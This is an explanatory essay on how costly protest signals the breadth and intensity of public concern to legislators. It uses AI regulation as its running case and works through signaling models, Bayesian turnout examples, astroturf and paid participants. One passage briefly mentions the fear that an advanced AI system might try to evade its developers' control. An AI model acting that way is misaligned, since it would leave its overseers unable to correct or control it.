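# Costly protest as a signal to policymakers about AI risk

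## What legislators know about public concern and what a crowd can add

Costly protest is political action in which people give up something, such as an afternoon, a day's pay or sometimes their liberty, to object in public. Political scientists and economists study it as a form of communication. A legislator cannot directly observe what her constituents think, and a crowd outside her office is one of the few things she can infer it from. How much she can infer depends on why people came.

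The same problem now arises over AI risk, a loose name for the harms people fear from advanced artificial intelligence, from lost jobs to a loss of human control over AI systems. By September 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate, though perhaps not quickly. One bipartisan House proposal would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

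### Breadth and intensity

A legislator deciding how to vote on such a bill wants to know the breadth and intensity of public concern. Breadth is the share of the public, or of her own constituents, that is concerned. Intensity is how much each concerned person cares, measured by what they would give up to have the concern addressed or whether it would change their vote. For example, if thirty of the forty people in an office want the heating turned up, the breadth of the complaint is thirty out of forty. Its intensity ranges from a clerk who would mildly prefer a warmer room to one who has started looking for another job because of the cold.

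Knowing only how many voters support a bill can mislead a politician who wants to stay in office. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 favor a bill and 30,000 oppose it, but only one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in ten. A legislator who backs the bill gains 700 votes and loses 3,000. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) formalizes this reasoning and finds that candidates who care only about winning votes will sometimes side with a minority even when they know what the majority wants.

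Elections measure very crudely how much people care about an issue. A voter casts one vote to cover every issue, and nobody can tell from the result which issue moved her. Hill repeats what a member of Congress once told the political scientist Richard Fenno, that not one voter in 20,000 could say how the member had voted, except on the one issue that affected that voter personally. Legislators still have to find out which issue that is for each voter.

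Letters and phone calls are more specific, and they come from people who cared enough to get in touch. But these people are self-selected, so a legislator's staff cannot infer the district's views from them. Some calls may also be automated. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024), an economic analysis of protests, petitions and polls, mentions senators' worries about such calls to their offices. Lobbyists can explain exactly what a bill would do to their clients, but policymakers often discount what they hear from a company's own people as self-interest, according to the sociologist Edward Walker in *The Industry Behind Turbotax’s Astroturfing* (2014).

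Polls are the best instrument for measuring how widely a concern is shared, but they have a known weakness in measuring how strongly people feel it. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) observe in *Who cares?* that the usual survey questions put people "in a world where talk is cheap", where respondents can call every issue very important without giving anything up. To test how much this matters, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to one of three questionnaires on ten policy issues. The first asked how strongly people favored or opposed each policy. The second also asked how important each issue was to them personally. The third gave each person 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies. The credits required rose with the square of the number of votes on an issue, so one vote took one credit, two took four, and ten took all 100. Respondents then made choices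 with something at stake, such as whether to donate to a gun-control group or write to a senator about the minimum wage.

The credit budget did best overall at identifying the people who went on to act. The plain question also did reasonably well, so the case for paying attention to crowds shouldn't rest on the claim that polls can't measure intensity. The researchers themselves judged whether a questionnaire had measured how much people cared by looking at what those people would do when acting took money or effort.

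### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money, effort or risk to send. The standard political example is a one-click petition signature, and the equivalent in the cold office is ticking "too cold" on a staff survey. People who are mildly chilly tick the same box as people who are miserable, and anyone who wants more heat has a reason to exaggerate. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017) models campaigns in which candidates' cheap talk tells voters something, but a listener needs some reason to believe a message that anyone could have sent.

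A costly signal is an action demanding enough that only people who care enough, or believe strongly enough, find it worth taking, so taking it reveals something about them. If an office manager hears complaints about the cold only at seven in the morning, the people who turn up are those who would rather lose an hour's sleep than spend another day in a cold office. The burden has to fall in the right range. The manager would learn nothing from a meeting with a free lunch, which everyone would attend, or from one at three in the morning, which no one would.

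The most common cost of protesting is time, including the hours of travel to and from the march. Travel also costs money, and hourly workers who march on a weekday lose wages. Some protesters risk their reputation with an employer or with their family. People who block an entrance risk arrest, and hunger strikers risk their health. Hill's list of costly political acts also includes campaign work, donations, letters and attendance at public meetings. In every case, the relevant cost is what remains after subtracting any enjoyment. Ekmekci and Lauermann allow for people whose cost is negative because they find a protest entertaining, and who would come whatever they thought of the cause.

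Giving up the same afternoon to protest is also harder for some people than for others. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, Gause (2020) argues that legislators are therefore more likely to support protesters from poorer groups than those from better-resourced ones. Gause explains in *Costly Protest and Political Representation* (2022) that groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters greatly to them, while groups with ample resources can protest regardless. On this view, a legislator should learn more from a march of night-shift cleaners than from an equally large march of professionals who set their own hours.

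Protest informs legislators about public concern only if people take on the burden of protesting voluntarily. If an employer orders two hundred staff to attend a rally, each of them gives up time, but their attendance shows a legislator only that they want to keep their jobs. Paying people a day's wage to attend also weakens the signal, because it compensates them for what they give up. A marcher's presence is evidence of concern about the issue only if she would have stayed home had she cared less.

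Politicians who dislike a protest understand this. Ekmekci and Lauermann cite Donald Trump's claim that the people protesting against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court were paid, and Viktor Orbán's habit, as Hungary's prime minister, of saying that the financier George Soros funded left-wing protests. A politician who makes this charge doesn't need to dispute the size of the crowd, because the size no longer matters if the charge is true.

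A voluntary crowd supplements a poll with a count of people concerned enough to make the effort to attend. It is still a poor measure of how widespread the concern is. A legislator who sees two thousand marchers cannot tell whether another twenty thousand or two hundred thousand people at home agree with them.

### The free-rider problem

People who agree may stay at home for a reason that has little to do with how much they care. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free-rider problem arises when each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, is likely to lose more by contributing than she gains from her own contribution, and has little effect on what the others do. A campaign for a law on AI meets all three conditions. If the law passes, it covers people whether or not they marched. Someone who wants the law can reason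 that if enough others march, she will get it anyway, and if too few do, her marching will not help, so she is better off staying at home in either case.

People are more likely to leave shared work to others when the group is large. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project fails without him, but that among a thousand neighbors, each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

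Purely self-interested people can rationally protest or stay home, so the argument is too strong if it is taken to predict that nobody will protest. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who developed much of the theory of protest as a signal, shows this with a small example in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997). Ten people would each gain one unit if a regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each privately knows her own cost of revolting, which may be anything from zero to one unit. In one stable pattern, everyone whose cost is below about 0.28 revolts, because each person has a 0.28 probability that exactly two of the other nine will revolt, which would make her own choice decisive. In another stable pattern, nobody revolts.

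Each protester's chance of making the difference shrinks as the crowd grows, and Lohmann accepts that crowds in the tens or hundreds of thousands remain a challenge for the theory. In Leipzig, for example, citizens demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays in the autumn of 1989, and more than 300,000 of them came out on November 6, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

Scholars have suggested that people protest because of altruism, social norms, leadership, the satisfaction of taking part and an inflated sense of their own influence. The motive matters to a legislator because a woman who marches out of duty to the cause has shown more about the cause than one who marches because her friends are going. Asking marchers about their motives afterwards may not reveal much. When the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, a large share said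 they had believed their own actions would have influence, but Lohmann objects that by then they knew the revolution had succeeded.

The free-rider problem also makes a small crowd hard to interpret. It may mean that few people care, or that many care but left the marching to others.

### Facts about the world and facts about the public

A protest might inform a legislator about the world, such as whether a policy is dangerous, a regime is corrupt, or a factory is poisoning a river. Or it might inform her about the public, such as who cares about an issue and whether they will vote based on it. The theoretical literature contains both ideas. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, a political leader takes a cue from the size of the movement, and Hill reads the model as one in which each citizen has some evidence about the same factual question. In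 Gause's account, protesters reveal how much an issue matters to them.

Leipzig is the best-known case of the factual sort. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* interprets the Monday demonstrations of 1989 to 1991 as a process that made hidden information about the regime public. The interpretation is plausible because East Germans had their own evidence from years of dealing with the state. They lacked a safe way to find out how many others had drawn the same conclusion.

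Evidence of that kind adds up only under certain conditions. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, each citizen receives a private clue about which of two policies suits the circumstances. The clues are independent given which policy is actually the right one, so many weak clues can together amount to strong evidence. But if each clue is too weak, the only possible outcome in the model is that the policymaker learns nothing from the number of people who turn up.

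Most citizens are in roughly that position, or a worse one, on the technical side of AI risk. They have not tested whether an advanced AI system would try to evade its developers' control, and most of what they believe about the question comes from the same few books, interviews and news reports. Ten thousand marchers who have all read one book give a legislator about as much evidence as the book itself. But an engineer who has resigned from an AI company may know something that outsiders do not, an illustrator knows whether she has lost commissions, and people who live beside a data center know how loud it is. A legislator who wants facts from a crowd should therefore find out who is in it before considering its size.

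Citizens have evidence about their own concerns that no expert has, so a crowd may be wrong about AI and still be good evidence of what voters care about. Legislators need this evidence at least as much as they need technical facts. Even if experts agreed that a system carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, legislators would still have to decide whether its benefits justified the risk, and the people who would bear that risk have a claim to be heard.

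### Professional mobilization and astroturf

The person who books the buses and applies for the permit for a protest is often on salary. In professional mobilization, paid staff or consultants recruit real participants, whether or not anyone discloses who funds the work. Walker found nearly 40 percent of the Fortune 500 on the client list of at least one such consultant. These consultants often look for unexpected supporters, such as representatives of low-income groups or local community organizations, because policymakers can't dismiss them as the company's own shareholders. Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* reports that some advocacy groups now hire consultants to do their organizing too.

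Astroturf is advocacy made to look like spontaneous citizen action by organizers who hide the sponsor, or pay or invent the participants. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) retells the usual story of the word's origin without vouching for it. In 1985 Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received a flood of letters opposing his plan to raise alcohol taxes, and said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. It is unclear whether the liquor industry wrote the letters itself, paid others to write them, or drafted them for real citizens to sign. The last would be a different offense from the first two, because some of the citizens who signed may have agreed with the letters.

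Alloing and colleagues sort such cases by whether the sponsor acts openly and whether the participants are who they appear to be. Friends of Glass presents itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles. Its supporters are real, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers. When Amazon employees supposedly tweeted against unionization, the sponsor was obvious, but it was doubtful whether the senders were really employees. Alloing and colleagues call a campaign genuine mobilization when the sponsor is open and the participants are real.

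Funding alone therefore does not make advocacy fake. Professional mobilization becomes astroturf when the organizers present it as spontaneous and hide who is behind it, or when they pay the crowd. A foundation that openly pays an organizer's salary is not astroturfing if the people she recruits come because they are worried. Nor is a trade association that openly invites its members' employees to a rally, though a legislator may reasonably wonder whether the employees felt free to decline.

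## Theory: how the cost of taking part makes turnout informative

A legislator can learn from a crowd even when she is sure some of the people in it would have come regardless. Lohmann explained how in her 1993 model of protest. In the model, a political leader chooses between two policies, and citizens hold private information that bears on the choice. Each citizen decides whether to do something costly, such as marching. The leader sees how many people took part, but not what any of them knew.

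### Extremists and moderates

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close a chemical plant that may be leaking solvent into the river. Some residents will march for closure no matter what their own water smells like or what else they learn about the river, because they have wanted a park on the site for years. Lohmann calls these unconditional participants extremists.

Extremists on the other side stay at home whatever they know. For example, a shareholder in the plant whose own well smells of solvent hopes the council will decide without learning about it. Lohmann's apathetic moderates also stay at home. They would be almost equally content with the plant open or closed, so they won't give up an afternoon to protest, even if they have noticed something the council ought to hear.

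That leaves the activist moderates. Consider a parent who would keep a clean plant open and close a leaking one, and who cares enough to give up an afternoon. She marches if her tap water smells and stays at home if it does not, which makes her an informative participant. The council can learn about the river from the size of the crowd only because some people behave as she does.

The council knows that the park enthusiasts will march regardless, so it subtracts its estimate of their number from the turnout. If it counts 900 marchers and estimates that 500 are enthusiasts, it concludes that about 400 people marched because of something they had noticed. In Lohmann's model, the leader changes policy if this figure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 300, the council closes the plant. If it had estimated 700 enthusiasts, the figure would have been 200 and the council would have left the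 plant open.

The discount limits what extremists can achieve. If the council subtracts the number of extremists it expects from the turnout, they gain nothing by marching, though they would hurt their cause by staying home, because the council would still subtract them. But a real council has to guess how many extremists there are, and councillors who want the plant to stay open have a motive to guess high.

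Much of what the town's residents know never reaches the council. Lohmann describes this information as trapped in "extremist and rationally apathetic pockets of the society". The water from the shareholder's well and the indifferent resident's tap is evidence about the river, but a count of protesters leaves it out.

### Turnout compared with expectations

Lohmann later extended the model to a series of protests, in which people see how many came to the last one before deciding whether to join the next. The political impact then depends on the difference between actual and expected turnout. A few protesters can have a large effect on public opinion when people expected none. A movement can also collapse suddenly after a huge turnout.

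Lohmann's (1994) main case was the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, and she followed forty-two of them, in five cycles. Once the demonstrations had made public some of the hidden information about how malign the regime was, further ones revealed little more, and they slowly died out. In the same way, a legislator who has seen 5,000 people at an annual march for four years learns very little when 5,000 come again in the fifth year.

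Organizers therefore take a risk when they predict a large crowd. A forecast of 20,000 may attract reporters and people who are unsure about attending, but if legislators believe it, a turnout of 8,000 will look like evidence that the public cares less than they thought.

Voters watch protests too, and a protest can mislead them. Lohmann (1994), in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, studied costly action before a vote. Such action can help voters avoid choosing the wrong policy. But the vote already combines some of what individual voters know, and protest may add noise, so the electorate is sometimes more likely to choose well if nobody protests first.

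### A model with costs and noise

Ekmekci and Lauermann's model can be used to calculate how much a policymaker should learn from a given turnout. The world is in one of two states, α or β. The policymaker chooses between policy A, which is right in state α, and policy B, which is right in state β. In the town example, α means that the plant is leaking and A means closing it.

The policymaker initially gives α a probability of q, and chooses A only if that probability rises above some level μ. Citizens would choose A at any probability above one half. If μ is 0.9, the policymaker and the citizens agree about what to do once they know the facts, but disagree when the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. Ekmekci and Lauermann measure this conflict of interest by the distance between μ and one half. They measure the burden of proof, which is how much evidence the policymaker needs to change her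 mind, by the distance between μ and q.

Each citizen receives a private signal, a or b. In the town, a is a smell of solvent and b is no smell. Signal a is more common in state α, but some people smell solvent when there is no leak and some smell nothing when there is one. Each citizen also has a cost of taking part, c, which is unrelated to her signal. The cost is negative for people who enjoy protests. F(c) is the share of citizens whose cost is below c.

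A citizen takes part if her cost is lower than the good she expects to do by adding to the crowd. A bigger crowd makes policy A more likely, so people with signal a expect to do more good than people with signal b and will accept a higher cost. The highest cost they will accept is c_a, and the highest that people with signal b will accept is c_b, which is lower. People whose cost is above c_a always stay at home, and those whose cost is below c_b always take part. People in between take part only if their signal is a, so they are the ones who make turnout informative.

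Expected turnout in state ω, where ω stands for either α or β, is then

λ(ω) = P(a|ω)F(c_a) + P(b|ω)F(c_b).

P(a|ω) is the share of citizens who receive signal a in that state. The first term counts people with signal a whose cost is below c_a, and the second counts people with signal b whose cost is below c_b. Subtracting expected turnout in state β from expected turnout in state α gives

λ(α) − λ(β) = [P(a|α) − P(a|β)] × [F(c_a) − F(c_b)].

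The first bracket measures how much more common signal a is when the plant is leaking. The second is the share of citizens who are informative participants. People who always come do not appear in the formula because they add the same number to the crowd in both states. If nobody's cost lies between the two cutoffs, the policymaker should expect the same crowd whether or not the plant leaks, so she learns nothing by counting it.

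The policymaker observes turnout t, which is this expected turnout plus noise, meaning variation that is unrelated to the state of the world and that she cannot subtract. Ekmekci and Lauermann assume that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It may come from errors in counting, which organizers and police often argue about, from an unpredictable number of activists who attend every protest, or from uncertainty about how much people mind attending.

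She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds on α = prior odds on α × h_α(t) / h_β(t).

The prior odds are q/(1 − q), her odds before the protest, and the posterior odds are her odds after she has seen the crowd. The terms h_α(t) and h_β(t) are the heights at t of two bell curves, one centered on λ(α) and the other on λ(β). Dividing the first height by the second gives how much more likely a crowd of that size is in state α than in state β. This ratio simplifies to

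exp{[(λ(α) − λ(β))/σ²] × (t − M)},

where M is the midpoint between the two expected turnouts. The odds on α therefore rise steadily with the size of the crowd. At some turnout T, the tipping point, they reach μ/(1 − μ), the odds at which the policymaker is indifferent. She chooses A if turnout is above T and B if it is below.

### Illustration: a crowd of 11,000

The states in Ekmekci and Lauermann's model are facts about the world, but the same arithmetic works for a fact about the public. Suppose a legislator represents a city of 100,000 people and wants to know whether concern about AI is broad, with 70 percent concerned, or narrow, with 30 percent. Five thousand residents will attend the protest whatever they think of AI. Another 10,000 will attend only if they are concerned. The remaining 85,000 will not attend either way.

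If concern is broad, the policymaker expects 5,000 people plus 70 percent of 10,000, or 12,000 in all. If it is narrow, she expects 5,000 plus 3,000, or 8,000. Random variation in turnout has a standard deviation of 1,000. On the day, 11,000 people come.

That is one standard deviation below what she would expect if concern were broad, and three above what she would expect if it were narrow. At that point, the bell curve for broad concern is e^(−1/2)/e^(−9/2) = e^4, or about 55, times as high as the one for narrow concern. If she had thought narrow concern four times as likely as broad, she should now think broad concern about 14 times as likely as narrow.

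The turnout she needs to see depends on her starting odds and on how sure she must be before she acts. Suppose she will support a bill only when she is 90 percent sure that concern is broad. If she starts at four to one against broad concern, she needs a turnout of about 10,900. If she starts at even odds, about 10,550 is enough. Near these numbers, small differences in turnout matter a great deal, because every additional 250 people multiply the odds of broad concern by about 2.7.

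The example also shows why the raw number can mislead. A crowd of 9,000 would favor narrow concern by 55 to 1, even though it would look large. In a smaller city where she expected 6,000 people if concern was broad and 2,000 if it was narrow, the same turnout would be overwhelming evidence of broad concern.

Odds this long depend on her being right about both expected turnouts and the noise, and a real legislator can only roughly guess all three. More noise would quickly lower the 55.

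### When free protest fails and cost helps

Ekmekci and Lauermann find that protests are most informative when taking part costs nothing, provided the policymaker and the citizens would act on similar evidence. In that case, everyone who had smelled solvent would march, everyone else would stay at home, and the council could almost work out the state of the river from the turnout. If the policymaker and the citizens disagree enough about what evidence justifies acting, a free protest conveys almost nothing.

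Suppose that marching costs nothing. The council starts at even odds and will close the plant only at odds of nine to one or better, while the residents would close it at anything better than even. Each resident judges by smell and is right two times out of three, so one resident's evidence changes the odds by a factor of two.

A resident who has smelled nothing affects the council's decision only if the crowd is one person short of changing it. If the crowd is that large, her neighbors' evidence must already put the odds of a leak at about nine to one. Her own clean tap water halves those odds to four and a half to one. She would still want the plant closed, so she marches. Every resident who has smelled nothing can reason the same way, so they all march. The crowd is then the same size whether or not the plant is leaking, and the council is right to ignore it.

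Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, first proved the general result that a policymaker cannot learn from petitions and protests if each citizen's signal is too imprecise, however many informed citizens there are. When signals are weak, even a small conflict of interest can prevent the policymaker from learning.

*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) gives a formula for a version with a fixed number of citizens, even starting odds and free participation. If r is the probability that one citizen's signal is right, a single signal changes the odds by a factor of r/(1 − r). The policymaker cannot learn anything from turnout if the odds she needs, divided by the odds the citizens need, exceed the square of that factor. In the town, the council needs nine times the odds that residents do, and the square is four. Residents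 would have to judge the smell correctly at least three times out of four for a protest to have any chance of working, and even that would not guarantee it.

The problem arises because the council decides what to do after it sees the crowd. Legislators don't commit in advance to how they will respond to a protest. If the council could commit to closing the plant whenever at least a fixed number of people marched, the march would work like an election, and elections are generally good at combining what voters know.

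Citizens can avoid the problem by sharing what they know before they decide. If five neighbors find that none of them has smelled anything, their combined evidence is 32 to 1 against a leak. That outweighs the 9 to 1 evidence for a leak that they would infer from a crowd at the tipping point, so they stay at home. Battaglini suggests that social media can help in this way. But Battaglini and colleagues point out that each group then acts as one person, so a thousand people in groups of five give the council only two hundred separate pieces of evidence.

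Ekmekci and Lauermann's other remedy is to make marching costly. When the crowd is at the tipping point, residents may want the plant closed whether or not they have smelled solvent, but those who have smelled it are more confident that closing the plant is right. With the numbers above, they will accept a cost about 2.4 times as high as the others will. Anyone whose cost falls between the two limits marches if she has smelled solvent and stays at home if she has not. The council can then learn from turnout again, even though residents' sense of smell is no more reliable and the council is no easier to persuade.

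Making a march costly does not always help. If the council needed only a little more proof than the residents do, a free march would already separate people who had smelled solvent from people who had not, and a costly one would only deter some of those who had smelled it.

How much turnout reveals depends on the cost of taking part relative to the stakes. Ekmekci and Lauermann observe that citizens can be too eager to protest for their turnout to be credible. If residents believe that a leak would kill their children, most of them will march on the faintest suspicion, and a council that needs a lot of persuading will learn little about the river. The same may be true of protests about AI. Someone who believes AI could end human life might reasonably march even if she thought the danger unlikely. Her presence shows how much she cares, but it is weak evidence that the danger is real.

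### Whether anyone would bother

Battaglini and colleagues accept that a cost makes it easier for informed people to distinguish themselves, but doubt that it adds much in a large population. One person's chance of changing the outcome shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Self-interested citizens with any substantial cost will then stay at home, and those who enjoy protests will come, regardless of what they know. Only people whose cost is almost exactly zero will act on their information, and there may be too few of them to matter. The free-rider problem is therefore also an objection to the idea that turnout carries information at all.

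Ekmekci and Lauermann reply that citizens may care about one another. In a population ten times as large, a marcher is about a tenth as likely to tip the decision, but ten times as many people benefit if she does. For someone who counts those benefits, the expected good from marching stays about the same. The argument still holds if people care less about others, but the protest then stays informative only at lower levels of noise. If people care very little about others, a noisy protest will generally be uninformative.

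The disagreement therefore depends on why people march, which a formal model can't settle. Opp, replying to Lohmann, complained that her model rested on unrealistic assumptions and had no empirical input, and argued that his surveys showed protesters overestimating their chance of success. This overestimation probably matters less than he thought. In Lohmann's example of a ten-person revolt, people who overestimate their influence by 10 percent revolt if their cost is below 0.297, instead of 0.282. Turnout can still inform a legislator when marchers misjudge their influence, as long as people who are more concerned, or more convinced, accept a higher cost than people who are less so.

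Citizens' expectations of the policymaker matter more. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, one outcome is always possible: the policymaker ignores turnout, nobody bases the decision to march on what they know, and neither side has reason to change given what the other does. Turnout can inform her only if the burden of proof is not too heavy. When few people march because of what they know, each additional one encourages others to do the same, because the policymaker pays more attention to a crowd that contains more of them. Once many do, the effect reverses, because people can leave the marching to others. A small change in costs can therefore end an informative protest altogether.

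The model also gives a reason not to infer much from the absence of a counter-protest. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that people often hold large protests against new highways and airports but seldom march in favor of them. When a policymaker leans strongly one way and citizens' signals are weak, only a protest against her leaning can draw an informative crowd. If a legislator inclined to leave AI companies alone sees thousands of people march for regulation and nobody march against it, she cannot conclude that nobody opposes it.

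### The same march from people with fewer resources

Battaglini's impossibility result concerns protests about facts, where other people's evidence can outweigh a citizen's own. That can't happen when the question is how much the citizen herself cares. When a legislator wants to learn how concerned constituents are, the cost of marching helps by sorting them by how strongly they feel.

A legislator can reliably judge from turnout how much protesters care about an issue only if she knows what taking part cost them. Gause builds a formal theory on this. The harder it is for a group to bear the cost, the more the issue has to matter to its members before they will protest, and a legislator who wants to be re-elected should take that into account when she sees who protested.

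Suppose that concern about an issue is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both night-shift cleaners and salaried professionals. A professional can take the afternoon off and marches if her concern is above 20. A cleaner loses a day's pay and marches only if hers is above 80. At the march, the professionals' average concern is 60 and the cleaners' is 90. If people vote on the issue when their concern exceeds 75, every cleaner in the crowd will vote on it, but fewer than one in three of the professionals will, so a legislator counting votes should pay more attention to a hundred cleaners at the march than to a hundred professionals.

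The legislator should also draw a weaker conclusion when the cleaners stay at home. Professionals who did not march have a concern of at most 20, with an average of 10, while cleaners who did not march may have a concern as high as 80, with an average of 40. Four in five professionals march but only one in five cleaners does, even though both occupations care equally about the issue. Gause's argument therefore implies an advantage only for poorer groups that manage to protest, not for those that cannot afford to. It also assumes that the legislator knows who is in the crowd and who paid for the day. Testing whether legislators really vote this way requires voting records.

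### Illustration: telling breadth from intensity

Even a legislator who knows exactly what a march cost each participant cannot tell from the march alone how many people share the concern. Suppose that the share of the public willing to act at cost c is

b × exp(−c/m),

where b is breadth and m is mean intensity, the average cost that a concerned person would accept. It helps to measure cost in hours. Signing an online petition takes six minutes with the reading, so c is 0.1, and a march takes six hours with the travel, so c is 6.

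In one city, 60 percent of people are concerned, but they would give up only an hour on average (b = 0.6, m = 1). In another, only 10 percent are concerned, but they would give up three hours on average (b = 0.1, m = 3). In a third, 60 percent are concerned, as in the first, and they would give up about 1.6 hours on average (b = 0.6, m = 1.58).

| City | Share who click | Share who march |
|---|---|---|
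| Broad, mild concern (b = 0.6, m = 1) | 54% | 0.15% |
| Narrow, intense concern (b = 0.1, m = 3) | 10% | 1.35% |
| Broad, slightly stronger concern (b = 0.6, m = 1.58) | 56% | 1.35% |

A legislator who looked only at petitions would think that people in the first city cared more than those in the second, by more than five to one. If she looked only at marches, she would think the opposite, by nine to one. Actions that take less than about 2.7 hours draw more people in the first city, while longer ones draw more in the second.

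The third city produces the same number of marchers as the second, although six times as many of its people are concerned. If each city has 100,000 residents, a legislator would see about 1,350 people outside her office in both cases, so she could not learn from even an exact count how widespread concern is.

The petition distinguishes the two cities, with 56 percent signing in one and 10 percent in the other. In general, two actions with different costs are enough to recover both m and b. The intensity, m, is the difference between the two costs divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shares of people who take each action. In the second city, the costs differ by 5.9 hours and about seven times as many people sign as march, so m is about 3. Substituting this into the formula gives a b of 0.1.

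With real data the answer would be much rougher. The formula assumes that willingness to act falls exponentially as the cost rises, and that everyone willing to act does so. The legislator would also have to know that the people clicking were her own constituents. Free riding is likely to distort the result, because a person who would give up six hours if the outcome depended on her may still leave the march to others, while hardly anyone needs to leave a click to others. Marches would then look too small compared with petitions, and the legislator would underestimate how much people care. A poll could replace the petition as the easy action, and it would prevent outsiders from being counted, since the pollster chooses whom to ask.

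## Theory: what organizers, subsidies and fake participants do to the signal

Most large protests involve somebody hiring buses, sending emails or raising money. Whether this help makes the signal less informative depends on who it adds to the crowd. An organizer can make it easier for willing people to come, pay people who don't care, invent participants, or inform and coordinate people who already care.

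In the earlier example of a city of 100,000, 5,000 residents attend the AI protest whatever they think, and another 10,000 attend only if they are concerned. An organizer changes the turnout the legislator should expect as follows.

| What the organizer does | Crowd if concern is broad | Crowd if concern is narrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Runs buses for 5,000 more people, who come only if concerned | 15,500 | 9,500 | 6,000 |
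| Pays 2,000 people who don't care | 14,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Pays everyone who comes, so that half of the 10,000 now come regardless | 13,500 | 11,500 | 2,000 |
| Invents 2,000 participants | 14,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Emails 5,000 people who had not heard of the protest and come only if concerned | 15,500 | 9,500 | 6,000 |

A legislator who knows what the organizer did learns more from turnout when the difference in the last column is larger, assuming the same amount of noise.

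### Whom each method adds

Free buses add informative participants. They bring people who live too far away to come on their own, but who would still stay home if they were not concerned.

Cheaper travel also makes each marcher's attendance weaker evidence of strong concern. In the earlier example of night-shift cleaners, concern ran evenly from 0 to 100, and a cleaner who would lose a day's pay marched only if hers was above 80. Suppose a fund replaces part of the lost pay, so that a concern of 50 is enough. Half the cleaners now march instead of a fifth, and the marchers' average concern falls from 90 to 75. If the fund pays so much that even indifferent cleaners march, the average falls to 50, the same as for all cleaners. Turnout is then no longer evidence of how much they care.

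Paying indifferent people to protest adds unconditional participants. If the organizer recruits them separately, both expected crowds grow by 2,000 and the difference between them stays the same. An offer open to anyone who turns up does more damage to the signal, because it also reaches people who would otherwise have come only if they were concerned. If the money brings them out even when they are unconcerned, the legislator can't learn anything from their presence.

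Inventing participants raises the count without adding any real people. This is hard in a public square but easy with letters, calls and petition signatures. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, give an intermediate case, quoting a public relations executive whose callers asked citizens to write to a politician and offered to write the letter for them if they had no time. The firm wrote some of the letters by hand, on "little kitty cat stationery" if the supposed author was an elderly woman, and varied the stamps and envelopes. The citizens were real and had agreed to the letters, but a legislator would think that someone had spent an evening writing when she had spent a few minutes on the phone.

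Informing people who already care adds participants whose attendance is informative, as the buses do. An email with the date and place of a march has little effect on someone who would not have wanted to go.

### Known and hidden payment

When 11,000 people came to the protest and the noise was 1,000, the turnout favored broad concern by 55 to 1. If the legislator hears that sponsors sometimes pay marchers, but doesn't know how many, the noise might rise to 4,000. The same crowd would then favor broad concern by only 1.28 to 1. Because she started at four to one against broad concern, she would still think narrow concern about three times as likely. The crowd needed to make her 90 percent sure that concern is broad would rise from 10,900 to about 24,300. The larger crowd is about twice what she expects if concern is broad.

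Suppose instead that she knows a sponsor has paid exactly 2,000 people who would not otherwise have come, and 13,000 appear. She subtracts the 2,000, and the odds are 55 to 1 again. In Lohmann's model, the policymaker discounts extremists in the same way.

Legislators can discount paid participation only if it is disclosed. Suppose concern is narrow and the sponsor secretly pays the 2,000. A typical crowd will then number 10,000 instead of 8,000. A crowd of 8,000 would have favored narrow concern by nearly 3,000 to 1, but a legislator who doesn't suspect the payment will think that a crowd of 10,000 favors neither possibility.

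Protesters' motives can be in doubt even when no money is involved. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention anecdotally that many people who protested against the Vietnam War came largely to socialize with friends. Nobody knew how many did, so no sponsor could have disclosed the number.

### When informed people stop coming

In the example so far, the same people march however noisy the count is. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, people respond to the noise, and informative participation stops entirely once the noise passes a threshold.

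In the model, noise makes any given crowd weaker evidence. It also raises the turnout the policymaker needs to see, often far above the turnout she expects, so each marcher becomes less likely to change the decision. Some people who would have marched because of what they know then stay at home. This makes the crowd less informative, so the policymaker pays it less attention, and more of these people stay at home.

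The collapse can be sudden. Suppose the town council expects 4,000 more marchers if the chemical plant is leaking than if it isn't, and the noise is 1,000. The council starts with odds of four to one against a leak and needs odds of nine to one in favor before it will close the plant. If every level of cost is equally common among residents, Ekmekci and Lauermann's formula gives the following results as the noise rises.

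| Noise | Extra marchers expected if the plant is leaking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,300 | about 4,500 |
| 1,700 | about 4,300 |
| 1,720 | none |

At first, a little more noise brings out more of the informed residents, because they can no longer count on their neighbors to sway the council. When the noise is just above 1,700, the only stable outcome is that the council ignores the crowd. The march still takes place, but only people who enjoy marching attend. If residents had kept behaving as they did when the noise was 1,000, the evidence from an average crowd in a town with a leak would still have favored a leak by about 15 to 1.

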